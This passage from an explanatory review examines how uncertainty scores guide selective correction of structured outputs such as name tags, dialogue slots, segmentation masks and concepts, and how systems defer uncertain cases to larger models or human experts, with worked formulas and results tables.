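The uncertainty score may also be less reliable after the search. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) cites evidence that standard scores sometimes fail to rise when the retrieved passages contradict the answer. If a system uses the same score after a search to decide whether to reject the new answer, it therefore needs a separate threshold, set on answers the model wrote with retrieved passages in its input.

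## How is uncertainty used to correct parts of a structured output?

A system can keep most of an output and send only the uncertain parts to a second model. In most of the studies below, the second model improved the output, but few test whether the uncertainty signal contributed to the improvement. The clearest test is in *Towards Integrating Uncertainty for Domain-Agnostic Segmentation* (Brouwers, Xing and Timans, 2025), where the refiner did about as well with a constant in place of the uncertainty map.

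### Many decisions, one output

A structured output consists of many linked decisions. A tagger that identifies names gives every word in a sentence a tag, such as "begins the name of an organisation", "continues it" or "outside any name". A segmentation network gives every pixel of an image a class, such as cell or background, and these classes form a mask.

Each element of a structured output has its own uncertainty, and so does the whole output. Suppose a tagger is 99% sure of each of 20 tags in a sentence and its errors are independent. The chance that the whole sentence is right is then $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. It is higher, up to 99%, if the errors tend to fall in the same sentences. It can't be lower than 80%, because the chance of at least one error is at most 20 times 1%, or 20%.

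For image masks, the probability that every pixel is correct is usually too low to be a useful measure. A 256 by 256 mask has 65,536 pixels. If each pixel had a 99.99% chance of being correct and errors were independent, the whole mask would be correct only about once in 700 times. Researchers therefore measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the two regions share divided by the total area covered by either. The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two regions' areas. Both scores are 1 for a perfect mask.

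The best way to combine element scores depends on which errors matter. For example, a model might have 99% confidence in each tag of a 40-word sentence and 98% in each tag of a 10-word sentence. Averaging the confidences ranks the long sentence first, which suits someone who counts wrong tags per word. Multiplying them ranks the short sentence first, at 82% against 67%, which suits someone who can only use a sentence if every tag in it is right.

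Multiplying also ignores the links between elements. *Position-Aware Self-Attention based Neural Sequence Labeling* (2019) notes that the correct label for a word often depends on the labels around it. Suppose a headline in capitals begins with "PARIS MATCH", and a tagger gives 40% to the magazine of that name, 35% to a match in the city and 25% to a match involving a player called Paris. The most likely tag for the first word is "begins an organisation", at 40%, and for the second it is "outside any name", at 60%. Together these tags describe an organisation called Paris, a reading to which the tagger gives no probability.

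A conditional random field (CRF) avoids this by scoring whole sequences of tags. For a sentence $s$ with words $w_1,\dots,w_n$, it gives the tag sequence $y$ the probability

$$P(y\mid s)=\frac{\prod_i \psi(y_{i-1},y_i,w_i)}{\sum_{y'}\prod_i \psi(y'_{i-1},y'_i,w_i)},$$

where $\psi$ measures how well a tag fits its word and the tag before it, and the sum runs over all possible sequences. The probability of the best sequence is a confidence score for the whole sentence that doesn't assume independent errors.

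Cui and Zhang (2019), in *Hierarchically-Refined Label Attention Network for Sequence Labeling*, point out that a CRF does not always beat tagging each word separately, because a strong network has already taken the context into account. Their model refines the tag probabilities of every word in several rounds, using the possible labels of the other words in the sentence, with no gate to select which words to refine. It improved accuracy on three tagging tasks.

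Correcting one element can create a new inconsistency. If a tagger has marked both words of "PARIS MATCH" as an organisation, a corrector that revisits only the first word may change it to a place. The second word is then still labelled as the continuation of an organisation name, but no word is labelled as its start. The corrector therefore has to use the neighbouring labels as input and be able to change them too, or a later step has to check the result.

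### Sending uncertain names to a larger model

In 2020, Gui and colleagues introduced an early version of selective correction for tagging. A first tagger labels the whole sentence, and a second step corrects only the uncertain labels. As with revised answers, a fair test compares this method with correcting every label and with correcting the same number of labels chosen at random.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ReFineG*, apply selective correction to texts that come with a picture. The task is to find each name in the text, give its type, and draw a box around the thing it refers to in the picture. A small tagger first finds the names. It learns from a few annotated examples and from additional ones that a language model writes. For a name $e$ with $|e|$ tokens, the uncertainty is the average entropy of its tags:

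$$U(e)=\frac{1}{|e|}\sum_{i\in e}\Big(-\sum_c p_{i,c}\log p_{i,c}\Big),$$

where $p_{i,c}$ is the probability of tag $c$ for token $i$. If $U(e)$ is above 0.8, the system passes the name and the picture to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a much larger model, which reasons step by step and corrects the entry.

The effect of the 0.8 threshold depends on the base of the logarithm used to calculate entropy, which the paper does not give. With the natural logarithm, which is usual in machine learning, a token whose probability is split evenly between two tags has an entropy of 0.69, so the system keeps it. Entropy can then exceed 0.8 only when the probability is spread over three or more tags. With base 2, the same even split has an entropy of 1, so the token goes to the larger model. Averaging can also hide an error at the edge of a name. If three tokens have entropies of 0.1, 0.1 and 1.5, the average is 0.57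 and the system keeps the name, although one wrong token makes the whole name wrong. A name that the tagger misses entirely also has no score.

Tang and colleagues measure the result with F1, which combines the share of predicted entries that are right with the share of true entries found. On the leaderboard of a 2025 competition that used military texts, the full system scored 64.6%, compared with 61.9% without the correction stage and 54.6% for the large model alone.

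The correction stage therefore added about 2.7 points. But removing it takes away both the gate and the large model's review, so we can't tell from this comparison what the gate contributed. Being selective could plausibly help, because the large model tends to mark redundant phrases such as "the MG5 machine gun" and might spoil names that the small tagger had right. Sending the large model every name would have tested this directly.

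### Slots marked "unsure"

A booking assistant can track what the user wants by filling in slots such as destination and departure time. Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reliability via Explicit Knowledge Boundary Modeling*, trained language models to mark each slot as "sure" or "unsure". They ran the models on training dialogues and labelled correct predictions "sure" and wrong ones "unsure", without correcting the wrong values. Further training rewarded useful marks. A second model, trained on explanations written by GPT-4o, then decides whether to keep, correct or remove each unsure slot. It cannot add a slot that the first model missed.

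The annotation determines what counts as a correction. In one of the paper's examples, a traveller asks for a train after 7:00, is offered one at 7:59 and accepts it. The refiner should change the recorded time from 7:59 to 07:00, because the annotation records the original request. Part of any gain may therefore come from the refiner learning such conventions.

The main measure is joint goal accuracy, the share of dialogue states in which every slot is right and none is missing. It is much stricter than scoring slots one by one. When the refiner checked every slot from an untrained Llama 3 8B on the MultiWOZ dialogues, slot F1 was 79%, but joint goal accuracy was only 36%.

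The table gives joint goal accuracy after refinement, in percent, for three sets of dialogues. The first model is Llama 3 8B, either as released or after training on 1,000 or 10,000 examples of the task. A slot is "improbable" if its average token probability is below 0.8.

| First model | Dialogues | Refine every slot | Refine improbable slots | Refine slots marked "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
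| As released | MultiWOZ | 36.0 | 24.2 | 56.3 |
| As released | BiTOD | 36.5 | 24.9 | 65.0 |
| As released | SGD | 13.6 | 9.6 | 28.1 |
| 1,000 examples | MultiWOZ | 42.7 | 45.4 | 59.1 |
| 1,000 examples | BiTOD | 70.9 | 72.7 | 77.7 |
| 1,000 examples | SGD | 38.1 | 39.5 | 41.5 |
| 10,000 examples | MultiWOZ | 63.2 | 67.4 | 71.5 |
| 10,000 examples | BiTOD | 80.8 | 81.3 | 82.7 |
| 10,000 examples | SGD | 44.0 | 43.5 | 45.4 |

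The fairest test of selection compares refining every slot with refining only the improbable ones, because both start from the same first model. Refining only the improbable slots lowered accuracy by 4 to 12 points with the released model, but with the trained models it raised accuracy in five of six cases, by up to 4.2 points.

This fits the break-even rule for revision. On MultiWOZ, about 20% of the slots that the released model was confident about were wrong, so skipping them left many errors in place. After training on 10,000 examples, only about 4% of the confident slots were wrong, so the refiner could spoil more correct values than it could fix. The same gate can therefore hurt a weak model and help a strong one.

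The "unsure" marks gave the best result in every row, but they come from a model with extra training on the task's dialogues, which can change its first answers as well as its marks. On MultiWOZ, the advantage over refining every slot shrank from 20 points with the released model to 8 with the best-trained one, which suggests the extra training explains part of the advantage. Refining every slot from the newly trained model would separate the two effects, but Zheng and colleagues do not report this comparison or test refining slots chosen at random.

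### A learned gate on every pixel

For images, the decision to correct can be a matter of degree. Kujur (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adds a small refining network to a model that outlines white blood cells. At each pixel $u$, the first model has a logit $z_b(c,u)$ for each class $c$: background, nucleus or cytoplasm, the part of the cell around the nucleus. The refiner produces a correction $\Delta z(c,u)$ and a gate $G(u)$ between 0 and 1, and the new logit is

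$$z_r(c,u)=z_b(c,u)+G(u)\,\Delta z(c,u).$$

Suppose a pixel has logits of 1.0 for cytoplasm and 0.8 for nucleus, and the refiner's correction subtracts 0.5 from the first and adds 0.5 to the second. The gate multiplies this correction. With a gate of 0.9, the logits become 0.55 and 1.25, and the pixel changes to nucleus. With a gate of 0.1, they become 0.95 and 0.85, and it remains cytoplasm. Training adds a small penalty for open gates, so the refiner learns to leave most of the image unchanged.

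The refiner takes the image, the class probabilities and five maps. Three of the maps measure uncertainty using the entropy, the margin between the top two classes, and how much the prediction varies when the image is flipped. The other two mark where the cell probably ends. Kujur trained the system on 280 images, chose its settings on 40 and tested it on 80. The baseline in the table averages the first model's predictions over four flipped versions of each image.

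| Measure | Baseline | After refinement | Images better / worse / equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice score | 0.960 | 0.961 | 55 / 25 / 0 |
| Dice score of the outlines only | 0.345 | 0.361 | 52 / 28 / 0 |
| Distance between outlines, in pixels (95th percentile) | 3.04 | 2.83 | 37 / 15 / 28 |

The gains are small but statistically significant, and most are at the edges of the cell and nucleus, where the refiner opens its gate. More accurate edges matter to a laboratory that measures the shape of a nucleus, even if the overall Dice score hardly changes. But the outlines became less accurate in 28 of the 80 images. Calibration also worsened, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy rising from 0.8 to 1.1 percentage points.

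Kujur tests the refiner as a whole and leaves tests of the individual maps to later work, so it's unknown how well the refiner would do without the uncertainty inputs. Removing them might make little difference, because four of the five maps are simple functions of the first model's class probabilities, which the refiner also receives. A network can learn from those probabilities to focus on pixels where the classes are nearly equally likely. The formula doesn't show whether the uncertainty inputs help either, because a refiner without a gate could learn to make its corrections small.

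*A Lightweight Transformer Framework for Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (Torabi, Gaihre and Majeed, 2025) uses the same formula inside a network that learns to outline objects from labels for whole images. Its training images have no hand-drawn outlines, so it learns from rough, automatically generated masks with many errors. An extra output estimates each pixel's aleatoric uncertainty, which is used in both the correction and the gate.

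Torabi and colleagues added the components one at a time and measured mean IoU on a standard set of photographs. The uncertainty output raised it from 73.1% to 74.3%, and the gated refiner raised it further to 75.0%, so the larger gain came before any correction took place. The uncertainty output also affects training, where it gives less weight to pixels whose automatic labels are doubtful. The refiner's gain can't be attributed to uncertainty alone, because the refiner also added new layers and there is no version of it without the uncertainty input.

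The results need some caution because the paper's figures are inconsistent. In its main comparison, the starting network scores 72.3% and the finished one 78.2%, a gain of 5.9 points. In a supplementary comparison on the same photographs, they score 77.4% and 79.8%, a gain of 2.4 points.

### The constant-map control

Brouwers and colleagues tested the uncertainty input itself using SAM 2, a general segmentation model from Meta that outlines whatever object a user marks with a box or a click. SAM 2 is very good on ordinary photographs but often fails on shadows, glass and camouflaged animals. The test collection contains more than 23,000 images from eight datasets, several chosen for such difficulties.

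One study compared four ways of estimating uncertainty at each pixel. The first alters the image slightly and repeats the prediction, and the second shifts the box the user provides. The third samples several plausible versions of the model's last layer, using the Laplace approximation. The fourth trains an extra output to predict the variance. The uncertainty estimates generally correlated with the size of the error at above 0.5, and the Laplace approximation did best.

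That correlation is partly a result of how Brouwers and colleagues define error, which is the distance between the predicted probability and the truth (0 or 1). A pixel with a predicted probability of 50% has an error of 0.5 whatever the truth is, and it also has the highest possible entropy. Uncertainty and error are therefore both high for such pixels, even if the uncertainty score can't be used to identify which of them the model got wrong. The correlation is still useful evidence, since many confident errors would have lowered it.

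For refinement, they ran SAM 2 a second time with the first mask and the uncertainty map as additional inputs. They compared this with three simpler versions. The first stops after one pass. The second adds another pass that takes SAM's own mask and a constant map of ones. The third uses the same constant map but replaces SAM's mask with the average prediction from the sampled last layers. The table gives the mean IoU in percent.

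| Dataset | First pass only | SAM's mask, constant map | Averaged mask, constant map | Averaged mask, uncertainty map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG (detailed objects) | 89.95 | 89.82 | 89.34 | 88.58 |
| COIFT (thin objects) | 94.77 | 94.73 | 94.74 | 94.73 |
| COD (camouflage) | 82.82 | 82.72 | 82.54 | 82.41 |
| MSD (spleen scans) | 87.86 | 87.91 | 87.25 | 87.49 |
| ISTD (shadows) | 65.71 | 66.53 | 67.89 | 67.70 |
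| SBU (shadows) | 66.11 | 66.27 | 67.37 | 67.26 |
| Flare (lighting artefacts) | 42.82 | 43.12 | 46.61 | 46.19 |
| Trans (transparent objects) | 84.87 | 85.05 | 86.54 | 86.49 |
| Average | 76.86 | 77.02 | 77.79 | 77.61 |

The method gained 0.7 points on average over the first pass, and more than 3 points on lighting artefacts, but the constant-map control shows that the uncertainty map clearly didn't help. The second pass added 0.2 points, the averaged mask added another 0.8, and the uncertainty map reduced the gain by 0.2. The constant map did better than the uncertainty map on seven of the eight datasets, though most of the differences are too small to prove that the uncertainty map does harm.

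When Brouwers and colleagues gave the second pass the true mask, the average rose to 90.9%, so the refiner can use a better mask and had plenty of room to improve. They suggest that it failed to use the uncertainty map because most of SAM 2 was frozen and could not adapt. They also trained the refiner on ordinary images, on which SAM is usually confident, so its training data included few examples of the uncertainty that arises on shadows or glass.

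The map may also have added no information. It is the entropy of the averaged probability at each pixel, so it is redundant if the second pass already receives those probabilities as its mask. A map of the disagreement between the sampled versions would carry more information, because two pixels with the same average can differ in how much the versions disagree. Even that map could only identify which pixels to check, not whether a pixel with a probability of 50% belongs to the object.

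Averaging helped on the four datasets with shadows, glass and lighting artefacts, but slightly worsened results on the other four. Deciding for each image whether to use the second pass might have kept the gains and avoided the losses, but the study does not test this different use of uncertainty.

### Repairing concepts from their neighbours

The signal had a much larger effect in a study of concept bottleneck models, which first predict properties that people understand and then use them to choose a class. A model for white blood cells might predict the colour of the granules and the shape of the nucleus before it names the type of cell. Such properties depend on each other, so reliable predictions of some can help correct predictions of the others.

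Sui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReCBM*, give the model three kinds of relations. Two concepts may tend to occur together, one may imply the other, or they may exclude each other. For each concept $j$, the related concepts suggest a probability $q_j$, and the model moves its own probability $p_j$ part of the way there:

$$p_j \leftarrow p_j+\delta\, r_j\, m_j\,(q_j-p_j).$$

Here $\delta$ is a learned step size, $m_j$ grows with the amount of evidence from related concepts, and $r_j$ is a gate whose value increases with the concept's uncertainty. If the model gives "purple granules" a probability of 0.2, the related concepts suggest 0.9 and the three factors multiply to 0.5, the new probability is 0.55. A second gate limits how much each concept influences the others, and a concept with maximal uncertainty has no influence. The model repeats the update five or ten times, so a correction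 can spread to further concepts.

To test the gates, Sui and colleagues reversed half of the predicted concepts and set each reversed concept's uncertainty to the maximum. They compared the full model with a version with every gate open and a version without relations. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy for concepts and for the final class.

| Dataset | Full model | All gates open | No relations |
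|---|---|---|---|
| White blood cells | 80.1 / 76.0 | 74.8 / 14.7 | 49.9 / 13.9 |
| Birds | 87.7 / 40.1 | 74.5 / 0.3 | 50.0 / 0.1 |
| Synthetic | 84.2 / 77.3 | 57.8 / 24.6 | 50.0 / 24.7 |

With every gate open, the relations still corrected some of the concepts, but the class predictions hardly improved because wrong concepts kept influencing right ones. The gates also respond to disagreement between neighbouring concepts, so uncertainty doesn't account for the whole difference. A related test left the wrong values in place and marked a growing share of them as uncertain. Accuracy rose with that share, so marking values as uncertain was enough on its own to lead to corrections.

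But the experimenters knew which concepts they had reversed, so the uncertainty score didn't have to detect errors. A real uncertainty score would miss some errors and flag some correct concepts. Training had also exposed the refiner to errors marked in the same way. Without artificial errors, the model's accuracy was competitive with that of other concept models. For each dataset, Sui and colleagues also show one example without artificial errors in which refinement improved the concepts. In the white blood cell example, the F1 for concepts rose from 0.67 to 0.83. Refinement also corrected the predicted class in two of the three examples, but three chosen examples can't show how often it helps. The large gains under artificial errors show how much a nearly perfect error detector would help this system, but they don't measure how well it repairs its own mistakes.

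The contrast with SAM 2 still suggests that an uncertainty signal is more likely to improve a correction if it adds information and the refiner has another source for the answer. A reversed concept's probability looks confident, so the mark gives the refiner information that the probability alone could not provide. The related concepts then supply evidence about the right value. The uncertainty map for SAM 2 probably added little new information, and it offered no alternative label.

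Marking a value as uncertain offers only limited protection. Sui and colleagues edited the most influential concepts of white blood cells to push the model towards a wrong class. Three edits succeeded 97% of the time when marked as reliable and 21% of the time when marked as uncertain. Five edits succeeded 85% of the time even when all were marked as uncertain.

### Keeping or rejecting a whole mask

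A laboratory may prefer to discard a bad segmentation rather than repair it. This requires one score for the whole mask, which good pixel scores don't automatically provide. Kujur's risk-coverage analysis ranks pixels by entropy and measures the error rate among those kept. The area under the risk-coverage curve fell from 0.0009 to 0.0007 with refinement, but such low values are easy to reach when most pixels lie well inside the cell or the background. They don't show whether the system could pick out the worst of the 80 masks.

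A gate that averages entropy over the whole image can even reject the better segmentation first. Suppose two images of the same size each contain a round cell, one with a radius of 80 pixels and the other with a radius of 20. In both, the network is uncertain only along a border 3 pixels wide, and a quarter of the border pixels are wrongly marked as part of the cell. The large cell has about 1,510 uncertain pixels and the small one about 380, so the gate rejects the large cell first. Yet the large cell's Dice score is 0.99, against 0.96 for the small one, because its errors are a much smaller share of its area.

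A better score, based on Chow's rule, would be the expected loss of the whole mask. If the laboratory's loss is one minus the Dice score, it can average the Dice scores between the mask it intends to use and several plausible masks from an ensemble. A low average means the mask would be poor if one of the alternatives were true. This score accounts for the size of the object and for links between neighbouring pixels, but it still fails when all the networks make the same mistake. Kujur, Torabi and colleagues, and Brouwers and colleagues all concentrate on improving masks, and none tests a rule for rejecting whole ones.

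## When does handing uncertain cases to another model or a person help?

Handing over a case helps if the recipient is more likely than the model to get it right, by enough to justify the cost. An uncertainty score indicates only how likely the model is to be right, not the recipient. Even so, deferring by this score often lets a cheap language model handle most cases with little loss of accuracy. But even a score that is very good at finding the model's errors can pick out cases that the recipient also gets wrong.

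### The deferral rule

If the model keeps an input $x$, the system's expected loss is the model's, $L_{\text{model}}(x)$. If the system hands $x$ over, its expected loss is the recipient's, $L_{\text{rec}}(x)$, plus a cost $c$ for the recipient's time or computation. As with Chow's rule, choosing the smaller loss for each input minimizes the overall loss, so the system should hand over exactly when

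$$L_{\text{rec}}(x)+c<L_{\text{model}}(x).$$

If every error has a loss of 1, deferring a case helps only when the recipient's chance of being right exceeds the model's by more than $c$, the penalty for deferring. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proves this for a pair of classifiers. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) shows that the rule reduces to ordinary rejection with a fixed penalty if the recipient's loss is the same for every input. The recipient's loss is rarely that uniform, as the examples below illustrate with $c$ set to 5 percentage points.

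| Input and recipient | Model's chance of error | Recipient's chance of error | Better decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scan, radiologist | 45% | 44% | keep |
| Sharp scan of a rare condition, radiologist | 20% | 5% | hand over |
| Photo of a car, model specialised in dogs | 40% | 70% | keep |
| Photo of a dog, model specialised in dogs | 20% | 2% | hand over |

A gate based on the model's uncertainty would hand over the blurred scan before the sharp one and the car before the dog, and both orders are wrong. If the system can reject cases, it may be best to leave the blurred scan unanswered. Madras and colleagues give a medical example in which a model is unsure about melanomas without pigment, but the doctor is even worse at recognising them. Even high epistemic uncertainty doesn't guarantee that handing over a case will help, because the recipient may lack the same knowledge.

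Handing over cases changes overall accuracy by the share handed over multiplied by the difference in accuracy between the recipient and the original model on those cases (*Benchmarking System One decision models against trained classifiers and language models*, 2026). If the system hands over 20% of cases and the recipient is 10 percentage points more accurate on them, overall accuracy rises by 2 points. The recipient's average accuracy on all cases is not part of the calculation.

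### From a cheap model to a costly one

A cascade arranges models in order of cost. The system runs the cheapest model first and returns its answer if the confidence is above a threshold. Otherwise it runs the next model, and the last model always answers. With two models, the average cost per case is

$$c_1+e\,c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two models and $e$ is the share of cases escalated to the second. The first model's cost applies to every case, including those it doesn't end up answering.

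Burleigh (2026), in *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?*, tested three pairs of models on 2,100 grading decisions. Each model read a student's conversation with a chatbot and judged whether the student had shown understanding of a point in mathematics. The small models also stated their confidence from 0 to 100. Burleigh compared the models' judgments with the majority vote of three experts.

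Claude Haiku 4.5 cost \$1.64 per 1,000 decisions and Claude Opus 4.6 cost \$9.49. Escalating 6.6% of the decisions brings the total to \$1.64 + 0.066 × \$9.49, or \$2.27, which is 76% less than using Opus for everything. A budget of \$4 would allow the system to escalate about 25%. Above 83%, the cascade would cost more than Opus alone. (This assumes that escalated cases cost the same as others.)

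The table gives the results for all three pairs. Kappa measures agreement with the experts beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect agreement. The same formula gives the costs of the other two cascades.

| Models | Kappa, small model | Kappa, cascade | Kappa, large model | Escalated | Cost per 1,000, cascade and large model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku and Opus | 0.783 | 0.802 | 0.819 | 7% | \$2.27, \$9.49 |
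| GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4 | 0.677 | 0.763 | 0.770 | 47% | \$3.54, \$6.88 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Pro | 0.740 | 0.783 | 0.810 | 13% | \$1.09, \$5.59 |

The Claude cascade had no statistically detectable loss compared with Opus, but the 95% interval allows a loss of up to 0.039. Haiku alone was only 0.036 behind Opus, so this test can't establish that escalating helped much. Burleigh attributes the Gemini cascade's shortfall to the small model's confidence, which took only three different values. But that cascade closed 61% of the gap between its two models, compared with 53% for Claude. The Gemini cascade was limited mainly because no tested threshold could escalate more than 13% of the decisions.

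Escalated cases are hard for the large model too. On the 139 decisions that Haiku escalated, Opus had a kappa of 0.47, compared with 0.21 for Haiku and 0.82 for Opus overall.

### When the first model's confidence is enough

Jitkrittum and colleagues prove that escalating the inputs the first model has the lowest true chance of getting right works as well as the best possible rule if the second model's advantage grows as that chance falls. Suppose the first model is right on 95% of easy inputs, 80% of medium ones and 60% of hard ones, and the second is right on 98%, 92% and 85%. The second model's advantages are 3, 12 and 25 points, so the hard inputs gain most from escalation. If the second model were right on only 62% of the hard inputs, its advantage there would be 2 points, and the rule would first escalate the inputs that gain least. The condition always holds when the second model has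 the same error rate on every input.

Their experiments deliberately broke the condition. In one, the first model recognised all the ImageNet classes, while the second had trained on every dog image but only 2% or 4% of the others. A gate based only on confidence sent the second model many photographs that weren't of dogs. In another experiment, some classes had random labels, so neither model could do better than chance on them and escalating those images didn't help.

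The remedy was a small extra network that estimates the second model's advantage from the first model's class probabilities. Training it requires labelled examples on which both models have run, but it can then make estimates for new inputs without running the second model. Deferring on these estimates gave better results than deferring on confidence in these settings, but had little or no benefit with ordinary models. The network can also overfit. When the dog specialist had been trained on 8% of the non-dog images, its advantage was harder to predict, and one version of the network did well only on its training data.

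### Cascades of language models

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, compared cascades built from eight language models on five benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With nine different scores, two-model cascades were on average 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model at the same budget. Allowing more than two models did not raise average accuracy in 118 of 135 comparisons, and raised it by at most 0.43 points in the rest.

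He also derives how much a score adds over escalating the same number of cases at random. Averaged over all escalation rates, the gain in accuracy for two models is

$$a_1(1-a_1)\big(\text{AUROC}_1-\tfrac12\big)-a_2(1-a_2)\big(\text{AUROC}_2-\tfrac12\big).$$

Here $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two models' accuracies. $\text{AUROC}_1$ measures how well the first model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones, and $\text{AUROC}_2$ measures how well that same confidence separates the second model's right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose the accuracies are 60% and 80% and $\text{AUROC}_1$ is 0.8. If the first model's confidence does not predict the second model's errors, the gain is 7.2 points. If $\text{AUROC}_2$ is also 0.8, the gain is only 2.4 points, because many of the escalated questions are hard for both models.

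Bouchard tested this with simulated scores that all predicted the current model's errors with an AUROC of 0.9. When the scores reflected only those errors, a third model raised accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. When they mostly reflected difficulty shared by all the models, the benefit disappeared. On SimpleQA, using such a score to decide which cases to escalate at the first stage was 1.8 points worse than escalating at random. This can happen when the first model is rarely right, because the first term of the formula is then small.

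The recipient also mattered in other recent tests. In *System Switch* (2026), handing a trained model's least confident decisions to a weaker reasoning model never raised accuracy, though it lowered accuracy less than handing over random decisions. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that passing on 20% to 30% of cases worked best for three types of hallucination, but every rate tested lowered accuracy for another type.

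*Conformal Cascade* (2026) replaces the confidence threshold with a set of plausible answers, whose size depends on the error rate the user allows. The system keeps an answer if it is the only one in the set and otherwise escalates the case. An allowed error rate is easier to interpret than a confidence threshold, but the set still reflects only the current model's uncertainty.

### Learning to defer to a person

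A model that works with a person can also learn which cases that person handles well. Madras and colleagues named this "learning to defer". They train the predictor and the gate, which decides when to defer, to minimize the sum of the model's loss on the cases it keeps and the person's loss on the rest. Their experiments used simulated decision-makers because data on real ones were hard to obtain.

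Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give a classifier one extra output for "defer". Each training example consists of an input, its true label $y$ and the person's decision $m$ on the same input. With $p$ for the network's softmax outputs, the training loss is

$$-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_{\text{defer}}.$$

The first term rewards the right label, and the second rewards deferring only on examples the person got right. Suppose three labels have true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the person is right 70% of the time. With unlimited data, the best outputs are these probabilities and 0.7, each divided by their sum of 1.7. That gives 0.29, 0.18 and 0.12 for the labels and 0.41 for "defer". "Defer" has the largest output, so the system hands the case over, as the deferral rule requires when asking the person carries no penalty.

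Mozannar and Sontag show that training the classifier alone, then comparing its accuracy with a separate estimate of the person's, can fail when the classifier is too simple to fit all the data. In their example, the person is perfect on one group of cases, and a linear classifier can fit only the other group. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and fits neither. If it is trained together with the gate, it concentrates on the group it can fit, and the gate defers the rest to the person. The deferred group makes up at least half of the cases, so this solution works only if the person has time to handle them.

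Collecting a reviewer's decisions on training inputs can be expensive. Madras and colleagues suggest pooling decisions from many people, since people often make similar errors, but a gate trained on pooled decisions would miss the strengths of any particular reviewer. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) describes a method that updates the deferral rule during use. In a test with three experts who each knew different types of image, the method chose more accurate experts than a system that deferred to one at random whenever its confidence was below 50%.

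### When the person changes

A person's accuracy can also change during the day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. A gate trained on average accuracy would send radiologists too few cases early and too many later.

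Mou and colleagues take time into account when deciding whether to defer to a person. One version learns a separate deferral output for each position in a work session, and another uses a recurrent network that also receives the person's recent record. They tested both on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts that followed the accuracy curves of three real annotators.

| Method | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
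|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning to defer | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Separate output for each position | 93.8% | 93.5% | 94.9% |
| Recurrent network | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |
| Recurrent network without feedback | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |

Removing all feedback about the person's answers lowered performance by less than half a point, so most of the gain came from learning a pattern that repeated exactly in the test. Feedback helped more when the person's accuracy dropped unexpectedly. Replaying the annotators' real answers gave similar gains, but with only 200 answers per annotator, the smallest gain was indistinguishable from zero.

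The system gets data on a reviewer's accuracy only from the cases it defers. If it stops deferring to a tired reviewer, it has no data to show when the reviewer has recovered. Mou and colleagues suggest deferring an occasional case to find out.

### Limits on reviewers' time

Reviewers can handle a limited number of cases. *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to score each case by how likely the person is to do better than the model, then send cases above a chosen percentile of held-out scores to the person. A team that can review 100 of 1,000 daily cases would use the 90th percentile. This controls only the average number of cases sent for review, and even if the cases are independent, the daily number will usually range from about 80 to 120. If cases can wait until evening, the team can rank the whole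 day's cases and review the top 100.

As with rejection, capping the share of deferred cases has the same effect as setting some cost $c$ in the deferral rule, as Jitkrittum and colleagues show under mild conditions. A busier team should therefore require a larger expected improvement before it accepts a case.

Flagged cases may also take people longer to review. In Burleigh's study, Haiku's confidence tended to be lower on decisions that took the human annotators more time, with a rank correlation of −0.43. A team that plans its workload from the average time across all cases will probably underestimate how long the flagged ones take.

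### Referral in medical screening

*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes CoDoC, a system developed mainly at Google that chooses between a diagnostic AI's opinion and the clinicians'. CoDoC uses past cases with known outcomes to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians were right at each value of the AI's predicted disease score. It defers to the clinicians in the range of scores where they did better. This range often includes scores near the AI's decision threshold, where the AI is uncertain, but its limits depend on the clinicians' past accuracy. The diagnostic AI doesn't need retraining.

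The CoDoC evaluation used past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had a biopsy-confirmed cancer within 39 months. Sensitivity is the share of these cancers that the system detected.

| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| Two readers, with arbitration | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour sensitivity | 71.0% | 95.1% |
| CoDoC, set to favour specificity | 68.3% | 96.9% |

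With the last setting, about 200 fewer healthy women would have had a false alarm. The paper's summary gives this as a 25% reduction compared with two readers, but the table implies about 20%. The summary also reports 66% less work for clinicians. The setting that favours sensitivity found about 14 more cancers but caused roughly 250 more false alarms. The study counts its specificity as "non-inferior" because it allows a loss of up to 5 percentage points, which is generous given that two readers wrongly flag only 3.9% of healthy women.

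CoDoC also reduced false positives for three of five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues found that no deferral rule based on the AI's score could have made a significant difference.

These comparisons used decisions that clinicians had already made, so nobody worked with the gate in place. Sweden's MASAI trial tested triage prospectively, using an AI's predicted cancer risk to decide whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram. In interim results from about 80,000 women, published in 2023, screening with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for standard double reading. The AI group also required 44% fewer readings. The radiologists in that group saw information from the AI, which may have contributed more to the higher detection rate than the triage did.

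### How people treat flagged cases

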